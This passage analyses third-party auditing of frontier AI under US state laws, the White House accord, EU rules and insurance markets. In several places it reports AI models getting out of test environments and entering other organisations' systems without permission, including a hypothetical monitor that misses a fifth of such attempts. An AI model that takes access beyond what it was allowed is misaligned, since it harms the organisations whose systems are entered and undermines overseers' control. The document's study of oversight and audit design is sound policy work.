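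A better approach is to measure the verifier's work directly. The state could repeat a random share of each verifier's tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, or give every verifier a model with a known fault and see which ones find it. Neither check depends on waiting for a disaster, but the state would have to employ people who can carry them out. This weakens the argument that using private regulators spares the government from needing such expertise. Neither California law requires routine re-checks. SB 813 also omits the March 2025 provision under which a certifier could lose its status if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

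### Virginia, Congress and the Carnegie report

Other legislatures are considering similar schemes. Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. Virginia's legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. Ideally, they would decide who checks IVOs before deciding how to license them.

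Connecticut has gone further. LawAI reports that its consumer-protection department can approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot, and that their certificates will help companies in court but not fully protect them. If companies apply, the pilot could show whether modest legal help is enough to attract volunteers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. Its earlier discussion draft required IVOs to judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate as well as whether the developer followed it, which would close the main gap in the Illinois law.

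California also has to decide how to carry out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a bargain in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what they say. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also argues that the choice of how detailed safety frameworks should be will shape the state's approach for years. More detailed frameworks would probably help auditors in Illinois too.

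The field is small, as the later jobs of the report's contributors illustrate. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another the California Office of Emergency Services, and Ball, an adviser, OpenAI.

In December 2026, California lawmakers proposed the Assure Act, which would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes auditors stationed inside the companies, much as METR's staff now are at Anthropic. Unlike the September laws, the bill would create demand for audits. But if it took effect before 2028, auditors could start work before the state had published its criteria for an IVO.

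## The White House accord: a voluntary promise to hire auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six companies promised to let outsiders check their safety controls. The accord is voluntary, unlike the Illinois act, but it may produce audits sooner because the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, while the Illinois requirement begins in 2028.

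"Super intelligence" in the title means AI. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in place of the older term, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord followed several incidents in which models got out of their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

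Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started thinking about a pact at a state dinner the week before, according to a source cited in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He then drafted it, according to reports cited in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The head of a company that would face the audits therefore apparently wrote the terms, whereas in Illinois developers suggested changes to a bill.

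Microsoft and Amazon, which both train their own models, attended the meeting but did not sign. No Chinese or European developer signed either. Any developer that did not sign can still save time and money by skipping an audit.

### Four layers of control

The accord fits on one page, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its terms in detail. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits". To see how the layers should work together, suppose a model in training tries to log in to a hospital's computers, which have nothing to do with its task.

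The first layer is internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and behavior during training and after release. They should cover threats including cyber, biological and chemical ones, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. In the example, monitoring software blocks the login and alerts an engineer.

The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults. The team might stage a fake login to see whether the software flags it. In the third layer, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. This auditor might compare the software's alerts with the network's records to look for logins the software missed.

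The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and the internal and external auditors, and must ensure that the company deals with any problems. This could matter a great deal, because a warning that stops with managers may have no effect. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who reports directly to board members gives them a chance to overrule such a decision. But a founder who controls most of a company's votes can decide who sits on the board.

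### The deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published them that evening. Stan lists these commitments:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
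| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee for a compliance review | 31 January 2027 |

The year-end roadmaps should cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). The companies also have to announce a process for monitoring how models behave in "critical areas", a term nobody has defined. There is no deadline for fully implementing the controls.

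Each company is supposed to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for its controls. An auditor who signs a fixed contract in December may therefore agree to a scope and fee without knowing what the audit will have to check. A sensible contract would cover only planning at first and set the scope of the audit in February.

Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor and check for conflicts of interest, so companies will probably turn to firms they already know. Faisal doesn't name any auditor appointed by the six companies. Anthropic may not need a new one, since the accord accepts an "evaluator" and Anthropic already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. The companies have promised to announce their roadmaps, but the published commitment on auditors doesn't include naming the auditors, so outsiders may not be able to tell which companies have met the four-week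 deadline.

The task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so it can do little about a company that misses a deadline. Its leaders warned AI companies in October that slow notification of incidents and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That meeting began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which will end on 12 February 2027. If the companies meet their January deadlines, the task force will see their standards before it has to decide, but probably no finished audit.

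### What the companies did not promise

The companies did not agree on any qualifications for auditors, so a firm that has never tested a frontier model could do the work. Illinois, by contrast, requires "demonstrated competence". The companies also did not define "independent", and the accord does not rule out an auditor that owns shares in the company, sells it advice or helped to build the controls.

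The accord is a little clearer about what the auditor examines, but the phrase "operating as intended" lets the company set its own standard. A filter designed to stop half of all requests for help with weapons would be operating as intended if it stopped half. An accountant performing a SOC 2 examination also checks controls that the client chose, but at least compares them with criteria that someone else wrote.

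The accord sets no date for finishing the audit, and the companies did not say how often they would repeat it. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and not have the work begin until the summer. The board committee is the only reader of the report that the accord mentions. The signatories expect the four layers to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but those people may never see the report.

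Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, criticised several of these omissions in November. She welcomes the accord but argues that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". She warns that a favourable report on a narrow part of a system may look like an endorsement of the whole, and says auditors need to be free to report findings the developer dislikes. She would set minimum qualifications for assessors, make them disclose conflicts of interest and methods, and have someone independent review the quality of their work. She would also require reports to state their scope and limits.

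Desai discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules would probably bring it business. She also has doubts about auditors who helped design a client's controls. A rule based on those doubts would disqualify some of Schellman's larger competitors but would not affect Schellman, which does not give advice. Still, her description of the accord is accurate, and her remedies are close to those that Brundage and colleagues proposed from outside the auditing industry.

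Another working auditor makes a similar request in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This argument is self-interested too, but careful pollution auditors in Gujarat were undercut in this way.

### Two audits that would both keep the promise

Suppose two developers, Alder and Rowan, use identical software to keep their AI agents out of systems they should not enter. Over six months, each company's agents try to enter such systems 500 times. At each company, the software catches 400 attempts and misses 100 that nobody there knows about.

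Alder hires the consulting firm that helped it choose the software. Two consultants spend three weeks reading descriptions of the controls and interviewing the head of safety. They then check a random sample of 25 of the 400 alerts and find that staff responded properly to all 25. They report to the board committee that the controls are operating as intended, and Alder announces that it has passed an independent audit.

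The consultants' sample could not have revealed the fault. The software produces an alert only when it catches an attempt, so checking all 400 alerts would have given the same clean result.

Rowan hires a mixed team that does no other work for the company. Its testers stage 50 forbidden logins of their own, and the software catches 40. This suggests that it misses about one attempt in five, although with only 50 trials the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 33 per cent. The team then finds that the software does not cover some of the computers on which Rowan trains unreleased models. The board committee delays the next release until engineers have closed the gap.

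| | Alder | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The consultants who helped choose the software | A mixed team with no other ties to the company |
| Models examined | Those on sale | All, including unreleased ones |
| Work | 6 person-weeks | 140 person-weeks |
| Main evidence | Documents, one interview and 25 alerts | Staged attacks, network records and interviews across the company |
| Finding | Controls operating as intended | The software misses about a fifth of attempts |
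| Who sees it | The board committee, and the public through a press release | The board committee, the government and the public, in a summary the auditors have approved |
| What follows | Nothing | A delayed release |

Both companies could say they had kept their promise. Someone who thought Alder's consultants were not independent would find no definition of independence in the accord and nobody to complain to. Alder's audit would not reach even AAL-1, because the consultants never queried a model. Auditing all six signatories would take 36 person-weeks if every audit were like Alder's and 840 if every audit were like Rowan's. Two specialists who each spent 22 weeks a year on audits could complete all six Alder-style audits.

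Rowan also looks worse than Alder. It has paid for more than twenty times as much work, lost time on a release and told the public about a fault that Alder shares. A company that expects customers to compare the two announcements has a good reason to buy an audit like Alder's. The accord would better guard against this if it required each company to publish the auditor's name, the scope of the work and the number of person-weeks, none of which would reveal a trade secret.

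The promise still has some value. Before the accord, the two imaginary companies might have had no internal team looking for faults in their monitoring and no board committee that had to read an outsider's report. A board member at Alder who knew that a missed attempt leaves no alert could ask the consultants how they had looked for missed attempts. The accord creates an occasion for that question but doesn't require anyone to ask it.

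### The case for a voluntary agreement

The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

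These statements are mostly praise, but they suggest a reasonable argument. Trump is concerned about growth. Investment in data centres has sped up the American economy and lifted the stock market, and he has vowed not to "stifle" the technology. A hasty law could slow that investment and require audits for which nobody has written standards. Under the accord, companies can try several kinds of audit and improve them at the regular meetings they have promised to hold. The signatories also accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so Congress could later require whatever had worked.

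The timetable gives this argument some support. If the companies keep to their dates, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing the accord, much faster than under the Illinois act.

The argument is weaker when an audit becomes inconvenient. Suppose an auditor asks for six more weeks to test a model while a competitor is about to launch. A company under a legal duty has to weigh the delay against a penalty, but a signatory of the accord risks only bad publicity, and may avoid even that by narrowing the audit's scope before anyone outside hears of the request. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

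Congress will also learn little from the experiment with different kinds of audit if only six board committees see the results. To learn which methods find faults, the government would need to see the reports, or at least a comparison of what each auditor did and found. The task force could ask for either now. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run its working group on the accord. Another of the task force's leaders is building a system for companies to warn the government about hacks and other incidents. Those warnings could also help test the audits, since an incident soon after a clean audit would suggest that the auditor had missed something.

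### Federal proposals for compulsory audits

Two weeks before the accord, OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. Licensed IVOs would do the audits, so the bill would settle who can be an auditor, which the accord leaves open. OpenAI had backed state laws before, but CBS News reports that this was the first time it supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. OpenAI still wants federal experts to do the most technical reviews.

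The bill has not become law, and it will lapse if both chambers have not passed it by the end of the present Congress on 3 January 2027. Its supporters would then have to introduce it again.

Amodei had proposed something stricter still in June 2026, in an essay called *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He modeled it on aviation, where a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has approved it. Under the plan, as Sellers describes it in *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo an independent investigation before release. The auditors would check whether the model could find and exploit security flaws, help with biological weapons, accelerate automated research in dangerous fields, or escape human control. If they found an unacceptable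 risk, the government could block the release, or reverse it if the model was already out.

Legislation on testing frontier models remains a proposal. Anthropic promised it "substantial financial backing", but the White House has so far preferred voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June encouraged companies to share their models with government auditors but did not require them to. Amodei welcomed the order as progress but wanted binding rules. Three months later he signed another voluntary agreement.

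Holger Mueller of Constellation Research said the June proposal had "the foul taste of a market leader that wants to freeze the market". Anthropic already has internal procedures much like the ones it wants the law to require, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a rival without them. The computing threshold partly addresses this concern because a small start-up would not reach it, but a well-funded newcomer would still have to pass tests that resemble Anthropic's own.

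The autumn's incidents exposed a weakness in the comparison with aviation. An aircraft can't hurt passengers before an airline buys it, but the models that entered other organisations' computers did so during testing, before any audit tied to their release would have finished. The accord also applies controls during training, so it is broader on this point than Amodei's June plan. His later proposal to place evaluators inside companies would help fill the gap.

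The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has set out eight conditions for effective third-party assessment. It warns that a badly built system could overlook the most important ways harm arises, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. These three failures are useful criteria for judging the accord and the two stricter proposals.

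The accord, as written, does fairly well on the first. It mentions weapons, hacking and unintended access to computer systems, although it omits the automation of AI research, which Amodei's plan partly covers. But a company that chooses the scope of its own audit can leave out its most dangerous model. Neither the accord nor Amodei's plan does well on the second. Both concentrate on catastrophes, so an auditor could follow either without checking whether a chatbot encourages emotional dependence in teenagers.

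The third failure is the greatest danger for the accord. Unlike the early version of California's SB 813, the accord gives companies no legal protection, but it lets them advertise an audit while keeping its contents private. The FRONTIER Act's licences would help only if the licensing body checked the auditors' work. Amodei's plan would do the most for the public, because a bad finding could keep a model off the market.

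That power also requires the most reliable tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, that it is hard to predict how people will use a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. If an auditor makes a mistake under the accord, a board committee gets a misleading report, but under Amodei's plan the same mistake could keep a safe model off the market for months or give a dangerous one the government's approval. The plan would therefore need an appeals process and a second team to repeat the most important tests.

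## The European Union: outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The White House accord lets the companies decide who audits them and how thoroughly. The European Union has a law on frontier models and a Code of Practice that details what developers should give outside evaluators. But a developer that looks for an evaluator and fails to appoint one can still release its model.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that the most capable models will cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how they can meet these duties.

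Signing the Code is voluntary and does not prove that a company complies with the act. Signing does give a company more predictability, because the Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation, but it must still obey the act (Euronews, 2025). Nvidia, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Four of the six companies in the White House accord have therefore accepted the chapter.

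For Meta, it matters whether the act itself requires outside evaluators. *AI Audits*, a 2025 memo comparing European and American rules, concludes that Article 55 imposes no general requirement for external audits. But in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, calls outside evaluators a "key element" of assessing risk under Article 55. Meta could argue that thorough internal testing is enough, and the AI Office would have to show why it isn't.

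### What a signatory must arrange

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must assess each systemic risk the model poses. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; humans losing control of the model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. For each risk, the signatory runs its own evaluations and, unless an exception applies, must also have independent outsiders run theirs.

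Outside evaluators should get adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, earlier test results, computing power and help from engineers. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission, so it cannot secretly train the next model to pass the same test.

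Four weeks with one model corresponds to about AAL-1, although a view of the model's internal workings belongs to AAL-2. The evaluators test the model but do not audit the company. At least once a year, signatories must assess whether their safety frameworks are adequate and whether they have followed them. Companies in Europe make both assessments themselves, whereas auditors in Illinois will check only whether a company followed its framework. The Code calls for outside auditors only "as appropriate", and for outside security reviews if the company's own expertise is inadequate.

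After releasing a model, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally cannot delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

The developer must also send the AI Office a Model Report, usually by the day of the release. The report includes all evaluation results that help explain the systemic risks, the reasons for choosing the evaluator, and any effect the evaluator's findings had on the decision to release. Only national security laws justify redactions. This rule is stricter than the one in Illinois, where the developer may redact the copy it sends to officials. The public may get a summary that leaves out sensitive commercial information.

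A signatory may not release a model if it judges the risk unacceptable. But it makes that judgement itself, using criteria from its own framework, so an outside evaluator who finds something alarming cannot stop the release.

### Who is qualified and independent

Qualified evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they evaluate, experience of testing models and good information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The Code suggests signs of expertise for evaluation teams, such as holding a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method or having worked in the field for three years.

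An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The Code does not specify whether an ordinary fee creates financial dependence. METR takes no fees from developers, so it should pass that part of the test. A start-up that gets half its income from one developer probably would not. It is less clear whether Accenture would pass, given its joint investment plan with Anthropic.

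The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. In July 2026, it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, who suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office published its response in October but may still change its views. If it publishes the scores, developers will find it harder to claim that they didn't know which evaluators to ask.

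### Two ways to release a model without an outside evaluator

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, such as a smaller, cheaper version of a model the developer has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also have no reason to expect new dangers. A flagship model that is more capable than all earlier models should rarely qualify.

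The other exception could apply to any model. A signatory may go ahead without outside evaluators if it fails to appoint qualified ones despite searching early and promptly notifying those it finds. The Code's example of a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A signatory that uses this exception must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

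Suppose a developer called Hawthorn plans to release its most capable model on 1 September 2027. In June it publishes a call for evaluators of biological risk, and three organisations reply. A university laboratory has excellent biologists but poor information security. A start-up has the skills but gets most of its income from Hawthorn. A non-profit is qualified and independent, but its staff are busy until October.

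Hawthorn could wait for the non-profit, but the Code does not clearly require it to. The Code also sets no minimum fee for evaluators, so a developer could make its search fail by offering too little. Hawthorn decides that it has failed to appoint anyone and relies on its own tests.

Hawthorn's framework treats the risk as unacceptable if the model can complete 30 per cent of a set of weapons-related laboratory tasks. Hawthorn normally leaves a safety margin of 5 percentage points, which sets the limit at 25 per cent. The model completes 22 per cent in Hawthorn's own test, so it would normally pass. If Hawthorn doubled the margin to 10 points because no outsider had tested the model, the limit would be 20 per cent and the model would fail. Hawthorn would then have to add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back. If it widened the margin to only 7 points, the limit would be 23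 per cent and the model would pass. Hawthorn has a launch date to meet, and the Code does not specify how much wider the margin should be.

An outside team might have got the model to complete 28 per cent of the tasks. When an outside team gets a higher score, the usual reasons are that it prompts the model better and has less to gain from a low score. Hawthorn's results would not show either.

Hawthorn must explain the failed search to the AI Office in its Model Report. It must still give outside evaluators free access to the model after the release. The non-profit could test the model in October, when customers would have been using it for a month. If the test revealed a serious danger, Hawthorn would have to update its report and might have to restrict or withdraw the model.

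Hawthorn could also combine the two exceptions. Once it has completed its assessment and sent in its report, the model can serve as the safe reference for a smaller version. Hawthorn could then release the smaller version without an outside evaluation too, and no outsider would have tested either model for biological risk before its release.

Developers can use the failed-search exception more often when evaluators are scarcer. If seven signatories each released two major models a year, and four evaluators spent four weeks on each of a model's four risks, each model would take 64 person-weeks. Evaluating all 14 models would require about 41 specialists, each spending 22 weeks a year on such work. If each developer released three models a year, about 61 specialists would be needed, more than the 50 assumed in the earlier calculation. Developers would therefore make it easier for one another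 to avoid outside evaluation by releasing models more often.

Some exception is reasonable, because without one a few busy evaluators could hold up every major release in Europe, and developers might hire unqualified people to meet the rule. But the exception could be much narrower. The AI Office could expect a developer to approach every evaluator it rates as qualified, offer a normal fee, and wait up to two months for one that is busy.

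### The Commission's power to do its own tests

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models itself and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Article 92 of the act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts may come from a scientific panel that the EU set up to support enforcement.

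| | Evaluation before release | Access after release | The Commission's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer, which must explain its choice | The developer, using criteria it has published | The Commission |
| What the evaluator may see | The model, including internal workings and the least protected version where appropriate | The released model and the least protected version, with their reasoning | The model, through access the Commission requests |
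| Who learns the result | The developer and the AI Office | Anyone, if the evaluator publishes | The Commission |
| What may follow a bad result | The developer adds safeguards or delays the release, if it judges the risk unacceptable | The developer updates its report and may restrict the model | Corrective measures or a fine |

The Commission's own evaluation comes closest to the Gujarat experiment, because the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. The Commission could test a model like Hawthorn's this way after a failed search, if it could find the specialists.

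Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly revenue. For Larch, the imaginary Illinois developer with revenue of $800 million, the maximum would be $24 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, monitoring of how people use models, and "external evaluation", according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Developers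 have more reason to hire outside evaluators if they have to answer a regulator's questions about them.

The AI Office also sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

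The act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have little power over a model until its developer prepares to sell it.

Martino Lena sees a further limit to the Commission's powers. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices, so that the AI Office could compare how companies make them. The list might reveal choices like Hawthorn's use of a 7-point margin.

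The AI Office is also considering evaluators who work inside companies, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on what these evaluators should see, how to settle disputes over scope, and when a developer may redact or delay their findings. The workshop may also discuss cooling-off periods and rotation of evaluators. METR's autumn review ran into several of these problems. A developer would find it harder to change a regulator's rules midway through a review than to change a private agreement.

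### Conformity assessment is a different check

These evaluations are separate from the AI Act's conformity assessment, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk mainly because of what people use it for, such as choosing job applicants or identifying people by their faces. The assessment checks whether the system meets the act's requirements before it goes on sale. In some cases a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by a member state, reviews the provider's quality-management system and audits it periodically. For many other high-risk systems, including most hiring software, the provider may do the assessment itself.

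When a company builds face-recognition software on a frontier developer's model, a notified body might examine how the company tests its software and handles complaints. It would not examine whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, or what other models the developer keeps in-house. A certificate for the software therefore does not show that anyone has audited the frontier developer.

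### Has the Code created demand?

There is no good public evidence that the Code has made developers hire more outside evaluators. Developers publish accounts of outside tests, but METR and Apollo Research were already testing models before the Commission published the Code in July 2025, so the outside tests in newer reports might have happened without the Code.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the outside testing of eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the Code's standard. A comparison at one point in time cannot show whether the Code changed what developers do, and this one came nine months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so any effect may take time to appear.

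The best evidence is in the Model Reports, which go to the AI Office. Each must explain why the developer chose an outside evaluator or why it had none. The AI Office could publish, without revealing trade secrets, how many models outsiders evaluated before release, how many relied on each exception, and how many searches failed because the qualified evaluators found were too busy.

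## How insurers could require audits: from policies for AI agents to compulsory cover for developers

An insurer that pays for a developer's accidents has a financial reason to find out how careful the developer is. During underwriting, when it decides whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions, it could refuse to cover a developer that has not had an audit, or charge it more. The developer would then buy an audit to save money, even if no law required one.

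### What an audit is worth to a careful developer

Suppose an insurer offers developers a policy that pays up to $100 million. Half of the developers are careful and have a 1 per cent chance each year of a $100 million claim. The other half are careless and have a 5 per cent chance. On average, a careful developer costs the insurer $1 million a year and a careless one $5 million. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it must charge each developer $3 million a year to cover claims, before adding expenses and profit.

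If a credible audit showed that a developer was careful, an insurer could charge it $1 million for cover. A careful developer would therefore pay up to $2 million for the audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so that could be enough.

Without audits, the insurer may not be able to keep selling at $3 million. Careful developers, whose cover costs $1 million to provide, may decide that this is too much and go without. The insurer would then lose $2 million a year on each careless developer that stayed, and would have to raise the price to $5 million. This is adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from the safe ones.

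In the example so far, the audit has only changed who pays. It makes accidents rarer if it persuades careless developers to improve. Once careful developers can prove that they are careful, a careless one pays $5 million a year for insurance. If it became careful and bought a $1.5 million audit, it would pay $2.5 million a year for the audit and insurance together, so it could spend up to $2.5 million a year on better safeguards without losing money.

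The insurer also has a reason to avoid lenient auditors. If an auditor passed every careful developer and a fifth of the careless ones, the developers that passed would cost the insurer an average of about $1.7 million each a year. If the insurer charged each of them $1 million a year, it would lose about $700,000 on each. Lenient auditors would therefore risk losing business, as strict auditors did in Gujarat.

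Insurance can also make a developer less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose safeguards that cost $3 million a year would cut a careless developer's chance of a claim from 5 to 1 per cent. An uninsured developer would save $4 million a year on average, so the safeguards would be worth buying. A fully insured developer with a fixed premium would save nothing. The insurer could make the developer pay the first $20 million of any claim, but the safeguards would then save the developer only $800,000 a year. To restore the incentive, the insurer has to make the price or the cover depend on the safeguards. It has to check that they exist, and keep checking, because a developer could switch them off after buying the policy.

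### Insurers that exclude AI

Many insurers are avoiding the risk instead of examining it. American state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from business policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Fathom, the non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, sponsored the study. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for such exclusions. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because an opponent in court alleged that AI was used. AIG won approval for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also reduce cover less visibly, by narrowing definitions.

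Other policies neither include nor exclude AI. This "silent" cover may account for more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to a study by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations, cited in Rosanes' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Silent cover creates no demand for audits, because the insurer has not set a price for the risk. Customers may also find that it does not pay their claims. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, it was unclear whether Hugging Face's own cyber insurance would pay. Most such policies pay only if a human broke in or sent malicious code, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*.

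CSIS considers lack of information the most basic problem. An insurer usually cannot see which models a business uses, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards it describes exist. Audits could supply much of this information. They would help less with another fear, that a fault in one popular model could harm thousands of customers at once. Insurers normally rely on most of their customers not making a claim in any given year. If a fault caused 10,000 claims of $1 million each, the total would be $10 billion, even if an auditor had correctly judged that each business used the model carefully.

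The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and the two scholars expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. The new specialist insurers give this view some support, although their policies are still small.

### Cover for businesses that use or sell AI

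AIUC has the clearest link between insurance and audits. It covers companies for up to $50 million and requires certification to AIUC-1, including the quarterly tests. Its policyholders include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani used to be METR's chief operating officer, so the company has some experience of testing frontier models. However, it mostly insures what other businesses build with them.

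Armilla insures businesses that use AI and offers performance warranties to companies that sell it. Its policies cover poor performance, invented answers and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer. Wahl writes that Armilla is working towards lower premiums for independently assessed businesses. If Armilla succeeds, a business could compare the price of an assessment with the discount, as the careful developer did in the example.

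Testudo began selling insurance in January 2026 to medium and large businesses that use generative AI, and its policies cover lawsuits. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists Vouch as another start-up in this market. Cristian Trout now works for AIUC but did the research for the paper before joining.

Some older insurers also check AI before covering it. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover that pays if an AI system does worse than a target agreed with the customer, such as a maximum error rate. Munich Re itself evaluated one insured tool, which screens mortgage applications. This works well because both sides can measure mistakes in routine decisions. Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they manage AI, which costs less than an evaluation but relies on honest answers.

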